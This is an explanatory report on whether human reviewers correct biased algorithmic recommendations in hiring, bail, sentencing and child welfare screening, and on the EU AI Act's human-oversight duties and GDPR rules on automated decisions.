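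In each trial, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five resumes and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were qualified white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signaled each candidate's race. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. The trials covered 16 occupations, half of them high-paying, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-paying, such as housekeeper.

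The researchers simulated the AI, so they could set its bias. In the first trial, participants saw no recommendations. In the other three, they saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The moderate bias either imitated the rates at which three real language models had favored white candidates or reversed those rates. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

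Three picks can't be split evenly between two groups, so each choice of three from the four qualified candidates favored one group. The table shows how often the choices favored white candidates.

| Recommendations | AI favored white men, high-status jobs | People did | AI favored white men, low-status jobs | People did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
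| Moderate bias toward white men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias toward white men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias against white men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias against white men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People reproduced a moderately biased AI's preferences with no detectable difference. They resisted a severely biased AI a little, but still followed its recommendations in 85% to 91% of trials. In seven of the eight biased conditions, people's choices differed significantly from those made without AI.

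The 90% figure is a share of trials, not of candidates. Even a participant who always followed a severely biased AI had to fill the third place with someone it had not recommended. If participants favored white men in 90.4% of trials, each white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white candidate about 55%, a gap of 40 points between equally qualified people. Without AI, the chance was about 75% for everyone.

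These results support the argument against relying on review much more strongly than the European experiment does. The reviewed decisions were far more biased than those people made alone, and only slightly less biased than the AI's own. When the AI's bias was moderate, which was meant to resemble real systems, review did not measurably reduce it.

A low opinion of the AI did little to help people resist its bias. In an exploratory analysis, participants who called its advice poor still shifted their choices strongly when a severely biased AI favored non-white candidates for high-status jobs. Participants who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only about 4 points, on average, when severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, recommending white men for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, but by 49.3 points when the bias ran the other way. Wilson told the University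 of Washington, where most of the team works, that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". Whether people find a bias obvious seems to depend on whether they have learned to expect it.

Some participants may not have been reading closely. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15%. The researchers excluded those trials and another 429 because of an error in how often the AI recommended candidates. The remaining 1,526 trials still show a very large effect, but a recruiter whose job is at stake might read more carefully than a participant paid $8.65.

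### Why the results differ

Assuming, as in the earlier calculation, that people either follow the AI or toss a coin, the European professionals followed it about 10% of the time and the Americans facing severe bias about 80%. The two measures differ, but that couldn't account for a gap this large. No experiment has varied the possible causes one at a time, so any explanation is partly a guess.

The most convincing explanation is that Wilson's candidates were equally good. Participants had to leave out one of four qualified men and had no strong reason to prefer any of them, so the AI's recommendation could decide whom they left out. Gaudeul's applicants differed visibly in education, income and interview score, so participants had other grounds for deciding. Real recruiters face both kinds of choice. If this explanation is right, they will miss an AI's bias mostly in close calls, where each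 decision is easy to defend and only the overall pattern is discriminatory.

The presentation of the advice probably mattered too. Wilson's AI recommended some candidates, while Gaudeul's graded both applicants on each characteristic and overall, which gave people more to disagree with. Gaudeul's participants had also just stated their own priorities and seen them displayed in a table. Someone who has just said that education matters most may be slower to accept a grade based on something else. Presentation also mattered in the crisis-line experiment, where an instruction changed decisions but a flag did not.

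The difference in pay explains less than it might seem to. The Europeans were paid for performance, and because the AI was better than they were at picking applicants, this small incentive should have led them to follow it more. It could also have made them think harder than the Americans, whose pay was fixed.

Disclosing the bias probably doesn't explain why Gaudeul's participants relied on the AI less than those in the other experiment, although only they knew what kind of AI they had. Those who knew their AI was fair followed it as little as those who knew theirs was biased. If knowing about the bias had held people back, those with the fair AI should have trusted it more. The long explanation of how the AI worked may have made participants wary of both kinds.

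Noticing a bias may affect people more than being told about it. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people worked with an AI that favored either German or Turkish candidates. Participants who noticed the bias relied on the AI less, but they may have been more skeptical to begin with.

The strength of the bias can't be the main reason, because Wilson's participants also copied the moderately biased AI. But it could matter how much of the advice was bias. In Gaudeul's experiment, gender and nationality were two of six characteristics behind a grade. The simulated AI in the American experiment chose among equally qualified men according to race, so its advice contained little except the bias.

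It is also unclear whether professional experience protected the Europeans. In Wilson's exploratory analysis, people with more hiring experience were not detectably better at resisting automated recommendations. Clinical training did not visibly help on the crisis line either. Gaudeul's professionals did no better than chance at the task.

### A bias test before the decision

Wilson and colleagues also tried a remedy by having some participants take a five-minute implicit association test before screening resumes, while the others took it afterward. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status. Someone who is faster when "white" shares a key with "high status" than when "Black" does is said to associate white people with high status. Employers sometimes use such tests in bias training.

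The University of Washington's summary says that "bias dropped 13%" among people who took the test first, but the paper's finding is narrower. In that group, the preference for Black candidates for high-status jobs was 13.0% higher, and the preference for Hispanic candidates was 12.7% higher. (These appear to be percentage points.) The main change for Asian candidates was a 12.6% lower preference for them in low-status jobs. The 13% figure therefore describes a shift toward candidates who don't fit the stereotype for a job, not a reduction in any overall measure of bias.

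The statistical support is also mixed. Taking the test first significantly changed how preferences differed between high- and low-status jobs (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% was significant. People's test scores did not predict their decisions, so if the test works, it may do so simply by reminding people that stereotypes exist. The whole session lasted about 25 minutes, so the experiment did not measure whether annual training affects decisions made months later.

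More importantly, the result doesn't show that the test made people less likely to copy the AI. The 13% shift combines trials with every kind of recommendation, including none, and the paper reports no significant evidence that the test's effect depended on which kind people saw. Such a shift would partly offset the influence of an AI that favored white men for high-status jobs, but it would push people further toward the choices of an AI that favored Black men for those jobs.

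Correcting the AI looks more promising. Wilson's participants chose evenly when the AI's recommendations were even, and in Gaudeul's experiment the fair AI removed the preference for women. But German professionals who used the fair AI were still as biased against Italians as those who had no AI.

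## Judges and child welfare screeners who overrule risk scores

Judges and child welfare staff overrule risk scores in real cases, where the decision can send a person to jail or start an investigation of a family. The recruiters and lenders in those experiments were not deciding real jobs or loans. In the records of judges and child welfare staff, some overrides widened a disparity and others narrowed one.

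### Bail by telephone in Kentucky

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky scored defendants with 12 yes-or-no questions to predict whether they would miss court or be arrested again before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) shows that being charged while another case was pending added 7 points, and having no verified local address added 2. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

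Judges heard only the defendant's risk level, not the total score. Within 24 hours of booking, a court employee phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged crime. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money to be released. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, who made up about 90% of cases. According to Albright, a judge could override this recommendation by giving the caller a reason as short as "flight risk".

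The recommendation made judges more lenient toward both white and Black defendants, but the effect was larger for white defendants. In the March 2024 version of the Kentucky study, Albright analyzed 142,089 cases by race, comparing changes in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with changes for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, from similar starting rates of about 31% and 30%. The two effects differed by about 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 15, calculated from the published standard error.

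Judges' discretion also produced a wider racial gap than the recommendations would have. If judges had followed every recommendation and required money from everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

However, most of the unequal response came from differences between judges. When Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the recommendation, the 8-point difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race.

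For example, suppose the recommendation raises the rate of lenient bail by 20 percentage points in a county with 950 white and 50 Black defendants, and by 8 points in a county with 600 white and 400 Black defendants. Even if every judge treats both races identically, the rate across the two counties rises by about 15 points for white defendants and 9 for Black defendants.

Kentucky's judges as a group departed from the same recommendation more often for Black defendants, but there is little evidence that individual judges did. The disparity would therefore not show up in a review of one judge's decisions, and training each judge to be even-handed would not remove it.

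Albright suggests that a recommendation may give elected judges less protection from political criticism in racially mixed counties. This is plausible but hard to test, because those counties may also differ in size, crime and the experience of their judges. The April 2025 version of the paper leaves out the racial analysis, which is a reason for some caution. But Albright notes that Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law found a similar pattern in actual releases.

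Other evidence does suggest that judges care about protecting themselves from blame. McKay points out that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when someone they released commits a crime or misses court. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

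### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia adds a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for people convicted of drug, fraud and larceny felonies. A low score leads to a recommendation against jail or prison, but the judge may reject it. *Judging Risk* reports that 46% of eligible offenders scored low in 2016.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac studied the score's introduction in the early 2000s. They first compared people just below the low-risk cutoff with people just above it, who were similar except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore affected sentencing, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

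They then compared sentences before and after the change, using felonies that the score did not cover as a control group. Overall incarceration for nonviolent offenses did not change. They also detected no change in the racial disparity, but that estimate is imprecise. In a six-year sample from Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), Black defendants' sentences rose by 6% relative to other defendants', with an interval from a 2% fall to a 15% rise.

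Even without a change, judges may still have treated people with the same score differently. The appendix also compares sentences for Black defendants and other defendants in the score's first years, adjusting for age, sex, marital status and employment.

| What else the comparison holds constant | How much longer Black defendants' sentences were |
|---|---|
| Risk score | 27% |
| Risk score and the guidelines' recommended sentence | 15% |
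| Risk score, recommended sentence and judge | 12% |

In Virginia, unlike in Kentucky, most of the racial gap remains among people sentenced by the same judge. Some of the gap may reflect facts that neither the score nor the guidelines include. The score probably didn't create it, since Virginia's judges were sentencing Black defendants more harshly before they started using the score.

The racial disparity grew in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence. According to a summary of the 2019 figures by the Equal Justice Initiative, an advocacy group, Black defendants there became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than equivalent white defendants, and their sentences were 17% longer. Stevenson and Doleac give two reasons: Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were more forgiving of a high score when the defendant was white. The second is a clear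 case of overrides adding to a disparity, but the evidence comes from a subgroup of courts that the researchers chose because of how those courts responded to the score.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. The study also found apparent discrimination against Black offenders, though it concluded that the AI recommendations markedly reduced jail time.

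Whether sentencing by score alone would have been fairer depends on what sentence is assigned to each score. In one of Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, every low-risk defendant goes free, and Black defendants' sentences rise by about 18% relative to others'. In another, low-risk defendants who would have gone to prison get a year in jail, and high-risk defendants get the average sentence for their score. Black defendants' sentences then fall by about 7% relative to others', though this could be due to chance.

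Judges' overrides reduced one disparity, between young and older defendants. The score treats youth as a strong predictor of future crime. If judges had always followed it, defendants under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points. Whether the judges were correcting a bias depends on the purpose of sentencing. Young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated them as less to blame for their crimes. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that always following the score would have led to less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young.

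### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge who jails a defendant against a recommendation to release never learns whether that person would have returned to court. Court records alone therefore can't show how often these overrides are wrong. Suppose a judge rejects 20 of 100 release recommendations for white defendants and 30 of 100 for Black defendants. The records would look the same whether the extra ten defendants would have fled or returned to court.

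Overrides that release people provide only partial information. If a judge releases 40 of 100 people whom the score marked for detention, the court will find out what those 40 do. But the judge presumably picked the 40 who seemed safest, so their behavior is weak evidence of what the 60 still in jail would have done if released.

Researchers can partly solve this where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, 6 of whom commit misconduct, and a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, 15 of whom do. The 30 extra releases account for 9 extra cases of misconduct, so about 30% of the people whom only the lenient judge would release would probably commit misconduct. This assumes that the lenient judge would also release everyone the strict judge would.

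Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical tools for this problem and applied them to bail decisions. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. In an example Albright cites from the same research, judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

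This is strong evidence against assuming that a judge's override corrects an error. Green also uses court evidence of this kind to argue against relying on human oversight. But people can improve on a risk score, and some judges did so consistently enough for the researchers to detect it.

Randomized trials avoid some of these difficulties by giving judges the score in some cases and withholding it in others. In Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues ran the first such trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score. Their preliminary results, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), show little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The results tentatively suggest that the score led the judge to avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions for some women and to make stricter ones for men rated as risky.

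A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the judge's decisions conflicted with the tool's recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and the tool alone would have done worse than the judge. Angelova and colleagues, who studied a different court and algorithm, found that the algorithm alone would have done better than most judges.

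*Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial of the same assessment in Utah. The researchers can see all the information the judges had, whereas Albright could not tell what the callers and judges in Kentucky had discussed. According to the paper, a decision to "release" someone means only that the judge did not require cash bail. The person may stay in jail because of other charges, so the records can also mislead anyone counting the results of overrides.

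The court studies suggest that risk scores have changed less than either supporters or critics expected. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the scores. Dyevre (2026) reviews the newer research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

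### Allegheny County's wrong scores

The strongest evidence that reviewers can reduce a tool's errors and disparities comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect, which means sending it for investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records of each family's past contact with child welfare, public benefits, the justice system and mental health services.

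The tool predicts whether each child will be removed from home and whether someone will report the child again. It converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker only the highest score for any child on the call. A removal score of 18 or more also brings up the label "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

After the launch, the county discovered that a software fault had been returning zeros for some of the family information, which made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. The fault gave them a rare chance to study how people respond to a faulty system in real cases, since planting such errors on purpose would be unethical.

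| Calls | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All calls | About 45% |
| Labeled mandatory | 66% |
| Labeled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other calls shown a score of 11 to 15 | Around 30% |

Workers used the scores but did not follow them blindly. They investigated calls that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. After the tool launched, they investigated 71% of such calls, up from 58% of the calls that would have earned the label before.

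Screeners were less successful when a score was too high. Except among the highest scores, they investigated such calls about as often as correctly scored ones. This seriously limits their review as a safeguard against discrimination, because a tool biased against Black families would probably score them too high.

The results of the investigations support the workers' judgment. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. However, outcomes are missing here too, because the agency does not visit the families it screens out. It may learn that a child is in danger only if someone calls again.

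These findings are also difficult to apply to discrimination, because De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the recalculated score as the correct one. The study therefore shows how workers cope with a malfunction, not with a bias in a tool that is working as designed. When the fault wiped out a family's history, the worker could still find it in the county's records. But if the agency has watched some families more closely than others for years, the records will contain that bias and appear to confirm the score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research that makes this criticism of the Allegheny tool, arguing that excessive surveillance and arbitrary decisions by officials become embedded in the algorithm.

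### Race and child welfare investigations

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the county introduced the tool. The screen-in rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. But this compares workers with the tool to workers without it, so it doesn't show what the disparities would have been if the tool had decided alone.

Cheng and colleagues made that comparison in a 2022 paper, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. Following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the screen-in rates of Black and white children. The workers' overrides reduced the gap to 9 points. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated every calculation and found that the main results held (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare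 Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, 2022).

This is the clearest field evidence against the claim that human review leaves a system's disparity in place. But the county never let the tool decide by itself, so the researchers had to choose which scores would trigger an investigation in order to compare people with the algorithm alone. A different rule could give a different gap. The Virginia comparison has the same weakness.

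A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also be intrusive and traumatic for the family. When workers overrode high scores for Black children, they spared families an unnecessary investigation if the children were safe, but left the children without help if they were in danger. The screen-in rates alone can't show which happened more often.

In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report a field experiment that randomized whether child protection workers could see a risk score for a call. Access to the score reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers may rely on stereotypes when they have no score, and that a low score prompts them to compare a Black child with other low-risk children.

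The tool reduced the workers' disparity in this experiment, unlike in Allegheny, where the workers reduced the tool's. Both can happen in the same office if people and scores tend to be unfair in different cases. The effect may depend on the staff. Workers in the experiment said they wanted greater equality, and the paper calls for tests where workers have different beliefs and training.

### What the screeners had that the judges lacked

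These studies did not test why their results differ, but the most likely reason is that Allegheny's workers could check the score against other information. They knew what the caller had said and could open the same county records that the tool used. A Kentucky judge heard a short description over the phone and could question only the employee who gave it.

Judges can catch some errors too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too low for violent offenses. A reviewer's profession may therefore matter less than what the reviewer knows about the case.

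Time probably helped as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues say the workers had time to inspect the records, while Kentucky's bail decisions took a few minutes. The workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with scores might find it harder to notice when one is wrong.

Allegheny's workers also needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label. They still screened out about a third of the calls with the label, so the rule evidently left room for disagreement. It might even have improved decisions by making two people discuss a difficult call, but the study did not test this. At naviHealth, by contrast, employees said supervisors pressed them to follow the prediction.

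Knowing the tool's limits seems to have helped the workers, even though they had apparently not discovered the software fault. The workers Cheng and colleagues interviewed said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the score left out. The tool gave them a number with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the original records.

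Most of Kentucky's racial gap came from judges in different counties responding differently to the same recommendation. The Allegheny study cannot detect that kind of disparity because it covers only one county's hotline. If every county in Pennsylvania used the tool, the state as a whole could still have a racial gap even if each county treated Black and white families evenly.

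## The European duty of human oversight and proposals to replace it

Allegheny County's workers could reject a score, and they had the time and the records to check it. European Union law is meant to secure similar conditions for reviewers in general. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems and names automation bias as a danger. Lawmakers have postponed that requirement, and it does not yet apply as of December 2026. Some critics think that individual reviewers are the wrong people to rely on.

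### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says human oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, especially risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. Lawmakers therefore expected reviewers to catch problems that good data and testing had missed.

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

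- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The provider has to make this possible only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The Act sets no minimum catch rate.

The Act gives separate duties to the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights. With a chest X-ray model, for example, the manufacturer designs the display and writes the instructions,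 while the hospital decides who reads the scans, how many they read in an hour, and what happens to someone who often disagrees with the model.

Article 26 is more relevant to the problems in the American insurance cases. A case manager whom physicians can always overrule lacks authority, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim probably lacks support.

Medical AI can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale, as it must for most diagnostic software. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage, the dispatch of emergency services, hiring and credit scoring. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults on their own initiative may fall outside both categories, because the classification depends on the provider's intended use.

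Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a provider can declare that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". No authority checks this claim before the system goes on sale. The exemption therefore depends on human review working, but a reviewer with automation bias may follow a system that its provider describes as mere support. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which probably rules out most hiring and credit systems.

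### Duties in force and duties postponed

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect a week earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty or permission | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on fully automated decisions (data protection law) | Already applies |
| Support for staff to learn about AI | Already applies |
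| Permission to use sensitive data to test for bias | Already applies |
| Human oversight of Annex III systems, such as hiring and triage | December 2, 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The duty to teach staff about AI is now weaker. Under the amended text, organizations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

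The permission to use sensitive data may matter more for discrimination. A hospital that wants to compare a model's errors by ethnicity needs to know its patients' ethnicity, information that EU law strictly protects. The amendment lets deployers process such data when it is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and no other data would suffice. They must secure the data and delete it afterward. But the law does not require deployers to run these tests.

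Older systems can remain exempt from the oversight duties for years. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a medical device before August 2028, it can keep selling identical units afterward without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic model in 2030 that neither Article 14 nor Article 26 covers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

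In December 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices, according to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School. The Commission could still write AI rules for devices later, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expects those rules to restore much of the Act's content. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, reports that the July 2026 amendment kept devices under both the AI Act and device law, as national governments wanted. The December proposal is part of a separate revision of device law, and a European Parliament committee has largely endorsed it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

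### Nominal review and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on explicit consent. An organization might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision, on the grounds that it is then not "solely" automated.

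In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. Lenders decide whether to grant loans, but the court looked at the whole process and held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final decision rests decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this applies even when the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organization could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

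On this reasoning, a European insurer whose doctors signed denials 50 at a time without opening them would probably be making automated decisions. The ruling's meaning is much less clear for a radiologist who looks at every scan and agrees with the model 95% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it that often, but a careless reviewer who rejected one output in 20 at random would agree with it about as often. The agreement rate therefore can't be used to tell whether a review was real, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human made a decision.

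The GDPR's remedy is also partly circular. When an organization relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result. If the first review was nominal, the remedy is a second human review, which helps only if the second reviewer defers less to the score than the first did.

The European Data Protection Supervisor takes a similar view of nominal review, but as practical guidance, not legal interpretation. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's output, the organization presume that the decisions are automated and treat the system as if it were operating by itself. Its examples include a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but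 observers noted that they frequently followed the rating.

Another assumption the same paper lists as unsafe is that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person. A system may not detect that a case is unusual, and even if it registers high uncertainty, it will alert someone only if its designers built in a way to do so. The supervisor therefore recommends confidence scores and automatic referral of unclear cases, such as a benefits claim with conflicting income records. This would help when the system's confidence is low, but a biased model can assign high confidence to wrong decisions about a whole group.

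### What awareness of a bias can achieve

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, and a warning about over-reliance would not address algorithm aversion or selective adherence.

The evidence that awareness prevents automation bias is weak. Explaining the problem to Skitka's students reduced only one of their two kinds of error, and planted errors misled the physicians in Lahore despite their training in AI. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people who knew that their AI was biased relied on it as much as others relied on a fair one.

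The provider also cannot control many of the likely causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, task difficulty and the social environment, most of which depend on the employer. Yet Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider, and Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the two articles together and extend the duty to deployers.

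Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat the duty as only a duty to warn users about automation bias. A manufacturer might add a paragraph to the manual and do nothing more. Since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they argue that providers should have to take measures that actually reduce the bias. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

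A warning can also make reviewers so distrustful that they reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that by naming only automation bias, lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as power does not shift to machines. That choice can harm patients when a doctor rejects a machine's correct diagnosis.

### Ability to detect errors and readiness to object

The psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues have a useful way to describe this tradeoff. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024), they analyze oversight with signal detection theory, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* does. The theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from the reviewer's readiness to object. A standard measure of the ability, called sensitivity, is:

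sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful override rate)

As before, z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If a warning makes reviewers more suspicious but no better at spotting errors, both rates rise and sensitivity stays the same.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, and a model is wrong for 10% of group A and 20% of group B. Reviewers initially catch half of the errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs. After a warning, they catch 69% of the errors but wrongly override 6% of correct outputs, so their sensitivity stays almost unchanged at about 2.05. The last row shows the results if better training or information raised the catch rate to 69% without adding wrongful overrides.

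| | Errors in A | Errors in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Before the warning | 68 | 116 | 48 |
| After the warning | 85 | 110 | 25 |
| Better detection instead | 49 | 78 | 29 |

The warning nearly halves the difference between the groups, but mostly by adding 17 errors to group A rather than by removing errors from group B, which has only 6 fewer. An auditor who looked only at this difference would prefer the warning to better detection, even though better detection leaves both groups with far fewer errors.

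A hospital should therefore find out which problem its reviewers have. If they often suspect an error but don't object, the hospital could change their targets or give them more authority. If they can't tell right outputs from wrong ones, they need better information, training or more time.

### Proving that a reviewer was biased

A patient who suspects that a doctor deferred to a biased model will find it hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision is rarely enough evidence, because the doctor might have reached the same answer alone, as doctors often did in the Spanish consultations. An expert could re-enact the review as an experiment, with and without the AI's advice, but this would usually cost too much and take too long.

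Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony about reviewers' working conditions is the most practical evidence for now. An expert could examine what reviewers were told about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions. Time records would have been strong evidence at Cigna, but they would be weaker against a radiologist who spent two minutes on a scan, since a careful expert may also work quickly.

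It can also be unclear what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer and colleagues in which a hiring system's provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but the person overseeing the system may still judge the selection fair.

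The numbers are too small to settle the matter. If the employer had drawn seven of these 20 people by lottery, three or fewer of the seven would have been women exactly half the time. If the employer had selected 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the employer could still argue that the applicants differed in their qualifications. The provider's 80% rule would not settle the legal question either. Laux and Ruschemeier note that European discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics.

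### Four conditions for effective oversight

If courts have to decide whether oversight was effective, they will need a definition. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions, all of which a reviewer must meet:

- **Causal power:** the reviewer can change the system's output or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the reviewer knows enough about the situation to recognize a risk and what would reduce it.
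- **Self-control:** the reviewer can choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull task can prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** the reviewer wants to reduce the risk.

These conditions help explain why review failed in earlier cases. Cigna's doctors could make decisions but lacked the necessary knowledge. Some of naviHealth's case managers knew enough but did not have the power to decide. A recruiter who wants to please an employer with a history of discrimination may have both power and knowledge but the wrong intentions.

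Epistemic access is the hardest condition to meet when the risk is discrimination. For example, more training would not let a triage nurse see a pattern of bias that appears in other patients' records.

Sterz and colleagues also find an important omission in Article 14's list, which requires reviewers to be able to interpret a system's output but does not mention its input. A nurse may interpret a recommendation correctly without knowing that it is based on a pulse oximeter reading that is too high.

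Some common practices can help with one condition and harm another. Making reviewers answer for their decisions may improve their attention, but requiring a report after each override may lead them to accept outputs they doubt. Giving one person two jobs can create a conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the candidates who look best on paper. The manager can't do both if the unfairness lies in how candidates look on paper.

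### Making the institution responsible

Green proposes requiring evidence that human oversight works instead of assuming it does. He studied 41 policies from around the world and concluded that they give people an oversight role that research suggests they often can't perform. In his view, such policies can also do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors blame the person who approved its output.

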